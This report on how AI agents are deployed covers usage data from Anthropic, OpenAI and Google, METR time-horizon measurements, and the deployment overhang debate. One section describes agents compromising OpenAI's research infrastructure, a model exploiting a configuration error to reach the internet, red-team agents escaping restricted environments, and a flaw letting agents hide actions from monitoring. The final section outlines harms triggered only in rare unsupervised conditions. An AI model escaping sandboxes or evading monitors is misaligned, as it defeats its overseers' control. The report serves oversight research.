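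Anthropic has made unattended runs easier to set up. In April 2026 it added "routines" to Claude Code, which AI Central's *The Agentic Runtime* describes. A user writes a prompt once and chooses a trigger, such as a time of day or a change to a project on GitHub. When the trigger fires, a full Claude Code session starts on Anthropic's servers, so the user's computer can be off. In the first weeks, people used routines to update their projects' outside software overnight and to check error logs after a new release. In June, businesses that build agents on Anthropic's platform got a similar scheduling feature, according to Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026).

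Ordinary subscribers had a version of this by October. EconoTimes' *Claude Duet’s Background Checks Draw on Subscribers’ Plan Limits* (2026) reports that Claude Duet reviews a user's connected accounts every few hours, and can draft replies to email, continue unfinished work and send a morning briefing. In November Anthropic published *Building always-on agents* (2026), a developer guide to agents that run indefinitely and decide when to act.

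None of these announcements shows how many people use the features. Anthropic's share prospectus doesn't give the number of Claude Code users either, according to Amplifying's *Claude Code*. The fall in Sunday's share of token use on Ramp is slight evidence that scheduled agents had not yet become a large part of business use. But the data end before Duet reached subscribers, and many scheduled jobs at companies run only on working days.

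Leaving out unattended runs probably makes Claude Code look more closely supervised than it is, since nobody is there to interrupt them. The effect on run lengths is harder to predict, because a script that sends Claude Code ten thousand short commands would lower the median, while an agent that works all night would add to the longest turns. It is also becoming harder to separate interactive runs from unattended ones. Nuro, one of the companies Anthropic describes using auto mode, has research agents that work overnight and deliver finished changes by morning. If an engineer starts such an agent by typing a prompt in the evening, the run would probably count as interactive, even though she is asleep for most of it.

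## ChatGPT, Google and the AI companies' own work

Anthropic can study its own users closely, but most people who use AI use other companies' products. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Google shows AI-written summaries to more than 2.5 billion people a month. Few people in these larger groups use agents. In June 2026, fewer than 1% of individual users of OpenAI's products had used Codex, its agent, in the previous four weeks. Yet Codex generated about a sixth of all individual users' output and most of the output on business accounts. Inside OpenAI, nearly all the text that staff generate with the company's products comes from Codex.

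### What people asked ChatGPT in 2025

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gives the best picture of ChatGPT use before agents spread. In July 2025, 700 million people sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on personal accounts, going back to May 2024. Software removed personal details, and then a language model with access to part of the earlier conversation sorted each message by topic, purpose and whether it was for work. Nobody on the team read the messages.

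About 49% of messages were "asking", in which the user wants information or advice, such as which of two bicycles to buy. Another 40% were "doing", in which the user wants ChatGPT to produce something, such as an email. The other 11% were "expressing", such as telling ChatGPT about a bad day. Among work messages, 56% were "doing", and nearly three-quarters of those were writing tasks. Programming made up 4.2% of all messages. Chatterji and colleagues contrast this with Anthropic's early 2025 data, in which programming made up 33% of work-related conversations with Claude.

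Like Anthropic's split between automation and augmentation, these categories don't measure agent use. A question about train times counts as "asking" but may trigger several web searches. Programming is the closest proxy because most agents at the time were coding agents, but many users were pasting code into a chat window. If an agent has to do more than look something up, agents probably accounted for at most a few percent of ChatGPT messages.

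ChatGPT users were also not moving towards delegation. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later, mainly because existing users changed their habits, and "asking" grew faster than "doing". Over roughly the same months, Claude.ai users delegated a growing share of tasks. By one estimate, ChatGPT had more than ten times as many visitors as Claude in April 2025, so the trend on Claude.ai was a poor guide to how most people used chatbots.

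OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, continues this series to September 2026 and uses the same three purposes. It covers only personal ChatGPT accounts, not business accounts or Codex. If a user moves her spreadsheet work from ChatGPT to Codex, that work disappears from the data. The data could therefore show ChatGPT use staying as conversational as before even if its users are delegating more work.

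### Few Codex users, much of the output

The main source on Codex is *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of usage up to 11 June 2026. OpenAI released Codex in April 2025 as a command-line tool for programmers and has since extended it to documents, data analysis and other office work. Its weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026) reports over 5 million weekly users in June.

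Johnston and colleagues compare Codex with ChatGPT in three groups, over periods of 28 days:

| Group | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals with personal accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| People with business accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | nearly all | 99.8% |

Output token counts exclude the history that models reread, so they are a stricter test than OpenRouter's totals. By this measure, humans were probably still ahead on OpenRouter in late September, but the agent was already ahead among OpenAI's business customers in June.

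The table implies that the average Codex user with a personal account generated at least 20 times as much text through Codex as the average individual did through ChatGPT. For business accounts, the ratio was about 10. So a small number of heavy users largely determines the shares in the right-hand column.

Johnston and colleagues also calculate Codex's share of output with each person weighted equally. Codex produced 88.3% of all output from engineers on business accounts, but only 26.8% of the average engineer's output. Ten engineers would give roughly this pattern if seven used only ChatGPT and three used only Codex, with each Codex user generating 18 times as much text as each ChatGPT user. The average share would then be 30% and the pooled share 89%. Lawyers show the same gap at a much lower level, with Codex producing 17.6% of their pooled output and 1.9% of the average lawyer's.

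Johnston and colleagues don't report how output divides between personal and business accounts, so their figures don't show whether Codex produces most of the output across OpenAI's customers. At Codex's June shares of personal and business output, it would produce more than half of the combined total only if business accounts generated at least about 72% of that total. This seems unlikely for June because ChatGPT has so many personal users, though business use of Codex was growing fast.

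Johnston and colleagues treat everything in Codex as agentic and everything in ChatGPT as conversation, though they acknowledge that neither is quite right. In the week before 11 June, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one outside tool. If people were still sending ChatGPT at least 18 billion messages a week, about 4 billion of them led to a tool call. Codex's 5 million users would each have had to send about 1,300 messages that week to produce as many turns that used a tool. So under Anthropic's broad definition of an agent, ChatGPT may have had far more agentic turns than Codex, though many were probably a single web search.

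Codex is also spreading beyond programmers. Between August 2025 and June 2026, the number of non-developers using it grew 137-fold among individuals and 189-fold on business accounts, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. These multiples are large partly because hardly any non-developers used a command-line coding tool in August 2025. OpenAI also launched desktop apps and opened Codex to free accounts during the period, which accounts for some of the growth. Non-developers' share of users is more informative than these multiples. Knowledge workers made up about 20% of Codex users by June, according to OpenAI's *Codex for knowledge work*, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers.

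Six people wrote the Codex study, and all of them worked for OpenAI, two as paid contractors. Constellation Research thought that OpenAI had published its June usage figures to win back attention from Anthropic as both companies prepared to go public. That is no reason to doubt the counts, but it may explain why OpenAI's summaries lead with growth multiples rather than the fact that fewer than 1% of individual users had tried the product that month.

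### Larger tasks and parallel runs

Codex users mostly ask for work on software, including writing, running and maintaining it. Johnston and colleagues used a small model, GPT-5 mini, to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request without AI. The requests came from 0.1% of individual users, drawn from those who let OpenAI train on their data.

In December 2025, 35.4% of these users sent at least one request that would take a person an hour or more. In May 2026, 70.2% did. For requests that would take eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

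These are shares of users who sent at least one such request, so they rise when people send more requests. Suppose one request in a thousand is an eight-hour job. A user who sends 20 requests a month has about a 2% chance of sending at least one, and a user who sends 300 has about a 26% chance. A fifteenfold rise in requests per user could therefore produce the whole increase with no change in the mix of tasks. That seems too large a rise for five months, so users were probably also delegating bigger jobs.

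The time estimates are rough as well. Johnston and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and its estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers. Competition problems are short and self-contained, so this test can't show whether the model can identify tasks that would take a full day. The estimates also cover the work the user asked for, which Codex may not have finished.

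The study adds up the time that all of a person's Codex turns were active in a day, counting pauses of up to 30 minutes and excluding batch scripts. It has no direct equivalent of Anthropic's turn lengths. The median OpenAI employee had 2.5 hours on 11 June, which could be one long run or fifty three-minute runs. Employees at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours, which takes about three agents working around the clock or more agents working part of the day. That figure was up 88% since 7 April. Outside OpenAI, daily run time was much lower, though at the 99th percentile it rose by about 25% for business users and 50% for individuals.

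Most Codex users outside OpenAI run one agent at a time. In the week before 11 June, 67.4% of business users and 63.9% of individuals never had two Codex turns overlapping for more than 30 seconds. At OpenAI, only 10.7% of users worked this way, and 28.6% had five or more agents running at some point. In Anthropic's view, experienced users monitor their agents instead of approving each step. A person running five agents can read the work of only one at a time, so the more agents she runs, the more her oversight depends on checking results afterwards.

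Users have also begun to save instructions for recurring work. A Codex "skill" is a set of instructions, sometimes with software attached, that the agent can reuse. The share of weekly users who invoked one rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June. Some skills, such as image generation, come preinstalled, so not everyone in that 26.6% had written their own.

### Google's tokens and ChatGPT's users

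Google publishes the largest token totals of any company cited here. At its developer conference in May 2026, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that Google was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month. The Polish technology article *Google pokazał swoją potęgę* (Spider's Web, 2026) gives his earlier monthly figures as 9.7 trillion in 2024 and 480 trillion in 2025. The May total was about four times what OpenRouter handled in October.

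Pichai's total covers everything that runs on Google's models, including features that call a model without the user asking. For example, Google may put an AI Overview, a short generated summary, above the results of an ordinary search. According to The New Indian Express' *Google to spend $190 billion on AI infrastructure as demand outpaces supply*, AI Overviews reach more than 2.5 billion users a month, and over a billion use AI Mode, which answers searches in a chat format.

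Google doesn't say how many tokens a summary takes. In a hypothetical case, each of the 2.5 billion people sees five summaries a week, and the model reads and writes 10,000 tokens per summary. The summaries would then use about 540 trillion tokens a month, or a sixth of Google's total, without anyone opening a chatbot or starting an agent.

Google's API figures come closer to measuring what customers build, and Pichai has updated them more often:

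| Reported | Tokens per minute through Google's APIs |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | over 16 billion |
| May 2026 | about 19 billion |
| July 2026 | 22 billion |
| October 2026 | nearly 32 billion |

Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai unveils strong Q2 results* gives the figures for the first quarter and July, and reports that Pichai attributed the increase largely to Google's cheaper Flash models. The May rate works out to about 820 trillion tokens a month, a quarter of Google's total at the time. The rest presumably came mostly from Google's own products.

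O'Shei (2026), in *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration*, argues that the API figure includes a significant amount of traffic from Search and Workspace, Google's office software, but offers no evidence beyond his own interpretation. The API figure probably consists mainly of customers' traffic, since it was far below the overall total in May and Pichai presented it alongside the number of developers using Google's models.

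The API figure doesn't separate agents from other uses. Pichai said in May that more than 375 customers had each processed over a trillion tokens in the previous year, but those customers could be running agents or processing documents in bulk. Ramp's data on cached tokens suggested that businesses use Google's models for agents less than they use its competitors' models for them.

ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are also hard to divide between chat and agent use. A person who asked one question in a week and a person who had ChatGPT browse websites for an hour each count once, and ChatGPT can search the web without the user choosing it. The total is still useful for comparison. The 5 million people using Codex in June were equivalent to about 0.4% of ChatGPT's September users. Codex has surely grown since June, but it would need 600 million weekly users to reach half of ChatGPT's total.

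### What firms report

Surveys of firms measure how many organisations have adopted AI, regardless of how much they use it. McKinsey, a consultancy, found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%.

The US Census Bureau asks a much wider range of firms whether they use AI at all, and about 22% say they do, up from 18% eight months earlier. Both results can be right because the Census figure gives every firm equal weight. A bakery with six employees counts as much as a bank, and small firms far outnumber large ones. A survey weighted by employees would probably give a higher share, since large firms adopt AI more often.

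"Scaling" is also the company's own description, and it can refer to one department or the whole firm. OpenAI's data show that the difference may be large. About one in six people with business accounts used Codex in a four-week period in June, and their organisations already pay for AI. A large company could therefore accurately report that it was scaling agents while most of its staff with access had never used one.

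### Inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Agent use is most advanced at the companies that build the models. In January 2026, Codex already accounted for more than half of AI use by OpenAI's engineers, while the company's legal and recruiting teams barely used it. In those departments, Codex's share of output reached about 20% by early April and about 75% a month later. OpenAI ran training sessions during this period and places no limit on staff usage.

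Johnston and colleagues present OpenAI as an example of what other workplaces may look like once the obstacles to adoption are small. Cost may remain a large obstacle. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and people at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. Over 21 working days, the median comes to about $12,600 a month, nearly a thousand times what the median company on Ramp pays per employee. OpenAI's own cost is lower, but an outside company would have to pay close to the list price.

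By the same month, agents at OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or about 25 hours, for every workday of human labour. Before June 2026, the agents' total time had been below the humans'. The ratio compares clock time and does not measure output.

The agents worked on code, technical help and monitoring experiments, and very little of their output was high-level planning. OpenAI announced that it now had an "automated research intern", its name for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

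Human direction remained common. OpenAI had a model classify research tasks by outcome and by how long a person would have needed for them. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, though the agent may have finished them much sooner. People may have intervened to correct the agent or because they had changed their minds, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was unclear. Still, the result suggests that half a day of human work was about the most OpenAI's researchers could delegate without intervening. Anthropic's employees also still intervened about three times per session in December 2025.

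In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised the work Claude led. Claude models made the ratings by inferring from written records who had the idea and who made the decisions, so an agent that documents every step may appear to have led work that a researcher steered in unrecorded conversations. The rise from February to August is more reliable than the 26% figure itself, provided that Anthropic used the same raters and its staff kept records the same way throughout.

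Anthropic also reports about 30,000 agents running at once on its main internal platform. If that number held all day, it would amount to 720,000 agent-hours, or 90,000 eight-hour workdays. Neither this figure nor OpenAI's 3.1 measures how many agents a person was watching. Research staff with 25 hours of agent time each in an eight-hour day can't watch all of it.

### The pause of September 2026

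OpenAI has twice restricted its own agents this year for safety reasons. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the system that ran its training environments. It then restored the system with tighter controls and paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release. On 7 August it moved work on GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, to more secure environments because of the model's possible hacking abilities.

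The August restriction mostly redirected work. In the following week, computing power for training Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while power for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the drop, leaving the total nearly unchanged. These figures cover experiments in training models, not staff use of coding agents, but OpenAI concluded more generally that computing power freed by new controls will go to other uses.

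In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI responded by pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This was a broader measure than the summer's, because a model can't act as an agent without tools.

OpenAI resumed training and internal use of these models on 1 October, 11 days after pausing them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI now bars internet access during training.

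The pause did little to slow the wider trend. It applied to OpenAI's own work with its most capable models, and while it was in force, agents on OpenRouter used 131 trillion tokens in the last week of September. OpenAI also kept using agents itself. As a test, it had teams of them try to break out of its restricted research environments. Some succeeded, moving between systems and reaching the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before training resumed.

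The security problems that led to the pause may have outlasted it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

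## METR time horizons: what agents can do compared with what they are allowed to do

How long an agent runs depends on what people ask of it, how fast it works and when they stop it. The safety research organisation METR instead measures how hard a task an agent can complete alone, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. The best models' horizons rose from about four minutes in March 2023 to at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026. Anthropic compared one of these horizons with the much shorter runs in Claude Code and concluded that people give agents less autonomy than the models could handle. Most of that gap disappears when both figures are in the same units, and agents do considerably worse on real work than on METR's tasks.

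### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The procedure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and relies on estimates.
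2. METR gives the model tools and runs it on every task six to eight times. Software scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check runs in which the model may have cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

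In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the formula for the curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms this simplifies to p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). If a model has a two-hour horizon and β is 1, the predictions are:

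| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

This model's 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. If β were 0.66, the curve would be flatter and the 80% horizon would be about 15 minutes.

The curve averages over tasks of the same length, but individual tasks differ a lot. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who can tell these tasks apart can therefore delegate much more safely than one who relies only on the 50% success rate.

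A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long the agent works. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up, so a model might finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes. An agent can also run for a long time without having a long horizon. METR counts solving a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row as doing a one-hour task a thousand times, because anyone could split the work up. Time horizons also don't measure how often people use a model as an agent.

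### From four minutes to at least 16 hours

METR has changed both its tasks and its statistics since it published the method in 2025, so estimates from different dates don't always match. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised suite with more long tasks, and re-estimated 14 models on it (METR, 2026). GPT-5's estimate rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. In March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

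The table separates the January estimates from later ones. Most of the later figures come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), which rounds them. A dash means the sources used here give no figure.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon, January 2026 | 50% horizon after the March correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 40 minutes |
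| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | – | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |

The recent estimates are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and the upper bound for Opus 4.5 in January was about 12 hours, 2.3 times the estimate. So Opus 4.6 may not have been much better than Opus 4.5, though its estimated time horizon was more than twice as long.

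Those intervals leave out some sources of error. In the reanalysis *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR treats each task's human time as exact and ignores failed human attempts. Counting the failures raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because tasks that some people failed are harder than the times from successful attempts indicate. If METR's contractors were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

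### How fast horizons grow

The doubling time is less sensitive to these errors, because a mistake that affects all human times alike shifts every model's time horizon by the same factor. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. He couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger contractors, which might matter more because it would make long tasks look shorter than they are.

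The choice of starting date makes a much bigger difference. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. METR's January 2026 release gave three figures from the same data:

| Period | Doubling time | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6-fold |
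| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The 89-day figure is based on the fewest models and is the most likely to change. The estimates also depend on task selection, and switching to the new suite alone cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. In the spring of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic each estimated a doubling time of about four months, with the institute's estimate being for the 80% horizon.

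Scores on a separate index also support a doubling time of about four months. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles for about every five points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, which implies 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days. This assumes that the same relation holds for models METR hasn't measured.

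METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption and, using 228 tasks and 26 models, finds that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

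This makes the speed-up since 2024 look more real. From GPT-4 to o1, models crossed most of the flat stretch, and horizons doubled about every six months. From o1 to Opus 4.6, when gains were harder to make, horizons doubled about every three and a half months.

### Measuring beyond 16 hours

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and few in the suite are hard enough. Thirty-one tasks in the January suite would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them.

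Little evidence separates the highest time horizons. With β at 1, the formula predicts that a model with a 16-hour horizon will pass 67% of eight-hour tasks and a model with a 32-hour horizon will pass 80%. If all 31 long tasks took exactly eight hours, the two models would differ by about four tasks, so one faulty task or lucky guess would noticeably change the estimate.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus made the fair objection in May that Mythos Preview had exceeded the range of METR's task suite only at 50% success, and that plenty of room remained at 80% or 95%. Naam puts the model's 80% horizon at about four hours, a length at which METR has more tasks. The 80% series should therefore be usable for longer, and it is also more relevant to anyone deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised.

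METR has since turned to other kinds of test. Its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, summarised in September (METR, 2026), used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a fixed budget and a test of conceptual argument. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's newest results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models did worse where success requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Opus 5.5 came closest, with designs rated "borderline above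 the bar". Models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

The highest time horizon in circulation is an extrapolation. Naam cites a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Nobody has tested models directly on enough tasks of that length to confirm the estimate. Newsroom America gives no horizon in hours for any current model.

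### The deployment overhang argument

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy compared METR's time horizon for Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, with the length of Claude Code turns, only one in a thousand of which lasted more than about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledged that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but took them as a sign that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it called a deployment overhang.

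If the overhang is real, changes in users' habits or companies' default settings could make agents much more autonomous without any improvement in the models. Long unsupervised runs could then spread faster than one would forecast from model capabilities.

The first problem is that 42 minutes is how long an agent works, while five hours is how long a person would take. METR puts the speedup only at "several times". If Opus 4.5 works five times as fast as a person, it would finish a five-hour task in about 58 minutes, and at three times as fast, in just over an hour and a half. The apparent sevenfold gap then shrinks to between 1.4-fold and 2.3-fold.

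The five-hour figure also assumes that a 50% failure rate is acceptable. For Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. At the same ratio, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would be at most 75 minutes. At five times human speed, the agent would finish a task of that length in about 15 minutes, and Claude Code's longest turns already last longer than that.

Whether a 50% chance of success is good enough depends mostly on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose a programmer has a five-hour job and redoes the work herself whenever the agent fails. If she can check the result in half an hour, she spends three hours on average when she delegates, so delegating is worth it. If checking takes three hours, she spends five and a half. METR's software checks results without taking up anyone's time, which is rare in ordinary work.

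METR's human times are also longer than the people who normally do the work would need. Its contractors start each task with no background, much like new employees, while an engineer who hands a job to Claude Code usually knows the project. Naam says an expert in the field can be up to ten times faster than METR's figures, so a task METR rates at five hours might take the engineer an hour or less.

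Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are too unrealistic to support such conclusions, and quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real work. The tasks involve no other people or agents, rarely penalise mistakes and seldom limit resources. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. A team may refuse to merge code that passes its tests. Witkin also says that the benchmark conveys almost nothing about whether AI will transform work, which seems too strong. A model that fails most half-hour tasks with clear instructions is unlikely to manage half-day tasks with vague ones, so the horizon at least helps identify work that agents probably can't do.

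A percentile of turn lengths also depends on what people need done. A user who wants a button moved doesn't need a five-hour run, however capable the model is. A long job may take several turns because Claude stops to ask a question or the user adds a request. Neither case shows that anyone is restricting the agent.

### Success on real tasks

Records of actual use avoid some of these problems. For its January 2026 report, Anthropic had Claude judge whether each conversation or API record succeeded and estimate how long the task would have taken a person. Anthropic then averaged the results for each kind of work in a US government catalogue of occupational tasks. The samples predate the release of Opus 4.5.

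In the API data, the success rate fell from around 60% for tasks under an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more. The fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. METR's comparable figures were two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about five hours for Opus 4.5, so the two methods seem to agree.

The agreement is weaker than it looks, because success falls with task length at very different rates in the two sources. With a 3.5-hour horizon and β at 1, METR's formula predicts 88% success on half-hour tasks. Anthropic's API data show about 60% for tasks under an hour, so there may be no length at which these users get 80% success. Part of the difference arises because each API record is a single prompt and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer job, and Claude may mark a step as a failure when the job later succeeds.

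On Claude.ai, success rates fell so slowly as tasks got longer that Anthropic had to extrapolate to estimate when they would reach 50%, which was at about 19 hours. Anthropic suggests that people use the conversation to break large tasks into smaller steps and correct mistakes along the way. If so, the 19 hours reflects what a person and Claude can do together, not how long a task Claude could complete alone.

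Users also choose what to bring to Claude, while METR assigns every model the same tasks. If people avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, its success rate will overstate its ability. Their choices can also hide progress, since people may give a better model harder work.

OpenAI has more recent figures on its own researchers, covering longer tasks that agents did without help. In November, it reported that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take humans two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

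The table gives a rough estimate of the time horizon on real work, based on those four percentages and on the assumptions that tasks in each range take its geometric mean (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and that METR's curve fits them.

| Month | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | Estimated 50% horizon | Estimated 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
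| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | about 2 hours 10 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, not far from METR's trend. The 80% horizon hardly moved. The 80% values could be off by a lot, because they are extrapolated from only two points per month to far below the range of the data. But Naam, a technology writer, got a similar number from OpenAI's fuller data. He puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes, after raising its success rates to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He gets about nine minutes for Google, which published one comparable chart.

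Naam finds that the benchmark trend would predict values 33 times as high for OpenAI's models and 41 times as high for Google's, which implies about nine hours and six hours. In September he read OpenAI's January to July figures as flat. With the longer November series, he describes growth at 80% success from June to October as dramatically slower than the benchmark trend and says the gap is widening.

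Some of the 33-fold gap arises because OpenAI's researchers know their own projects. If the full tenfold difference in human speed applies, about a threefold gap remains. Naam's conclusion also concerns 80% success, whereas at 50%, by the rough estimate above, OpenAI's agents have been improving at close to the benchmark's pace. The two results are consistent if agents are learning to do longer jobs some of the time but still fail many short ones for reasons unrelated to length, such as a missing permission or an unclear request.

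Average success rates also hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article on the same report, adds OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. A shift towards monitoring tasks would raise the average success rate even if the agents had not improved.

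### Whether longer horizons lead to longer runs

In the autumn of 2025, the best Claude model's METR time horizon rose from about two hours to about five. Over the same period, the longest turns in Claude Code nearly doubled in length, though the typical turn hardly changed. A longer horizon matters only to the few users whose tasks are big enough to need it, so it should mainly lengthen the longest turns.

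A model with a longer time horizon may also finish the same job sooner, because it can get the code right the first time and skip several rounds of testing and repair. Whether runs get longer overall depends on how quickly people move on to bigger jobs.

People seem willing to give agents long tasks. In May 2026 about a quarter of individual Codex users sent at least one request for work that would take a person eight hours or more. Even OpenAI's own agents completed only 13% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in March, so many of those users were probably asking for more than the agent could do alone. At least in the size of the jobs people hand over, this is the opposite of an overhang, in which agents can do more than people ask of them.

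OpenAI's researchers have added autonomy mainly by running more agents at once. By October, agents worked 5.7 eight-hour days (about 46 hours) per researcher per working day, up from 0.5. More than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16. Agent time grew 11-fold, much more than the estimated time horizon did.

Time horizons therefore predict whether deployed runs will get longer or shorter but are a poor guide to how long they are. Horizons show roughly how large a job an agent might finish alone, while run lengths also depend on the agent's speed, how many agents share the work and how easily someone can check the result. Anthropic could test for an overhang more directly by grouping Claude Code turns by how long the task would take a human and comparing success rates with and without interruptions. If uninterrupted runs on five-hour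 tasks succeeded as often as interrupted ones, people would be watching more closely than they need to.

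## How often long, unsupervised or irreversible agent actions occur

About one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasts longer than roughly 42 minutes, and 0.8% of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its API appeared irreversible. Agents do so much work that these events still happen often. The danger depends on how often a model would do harm in such situations, which can't be measured from usage data. Researchers have begun to forecast rare misbehaviour from small tests, but mostly for single replies rather than long agent runs.

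### The argument from rare situations

A model might act on a harmful goal only when several conditions hold at once, for example when it is hours into a task, has a password to a company's server and is unsupervised. Such situations can make up a tiny share of AI use and still arise many times a day. A kind of harm that nobody saw in testing could therefore appear soon after release and keep recurring.

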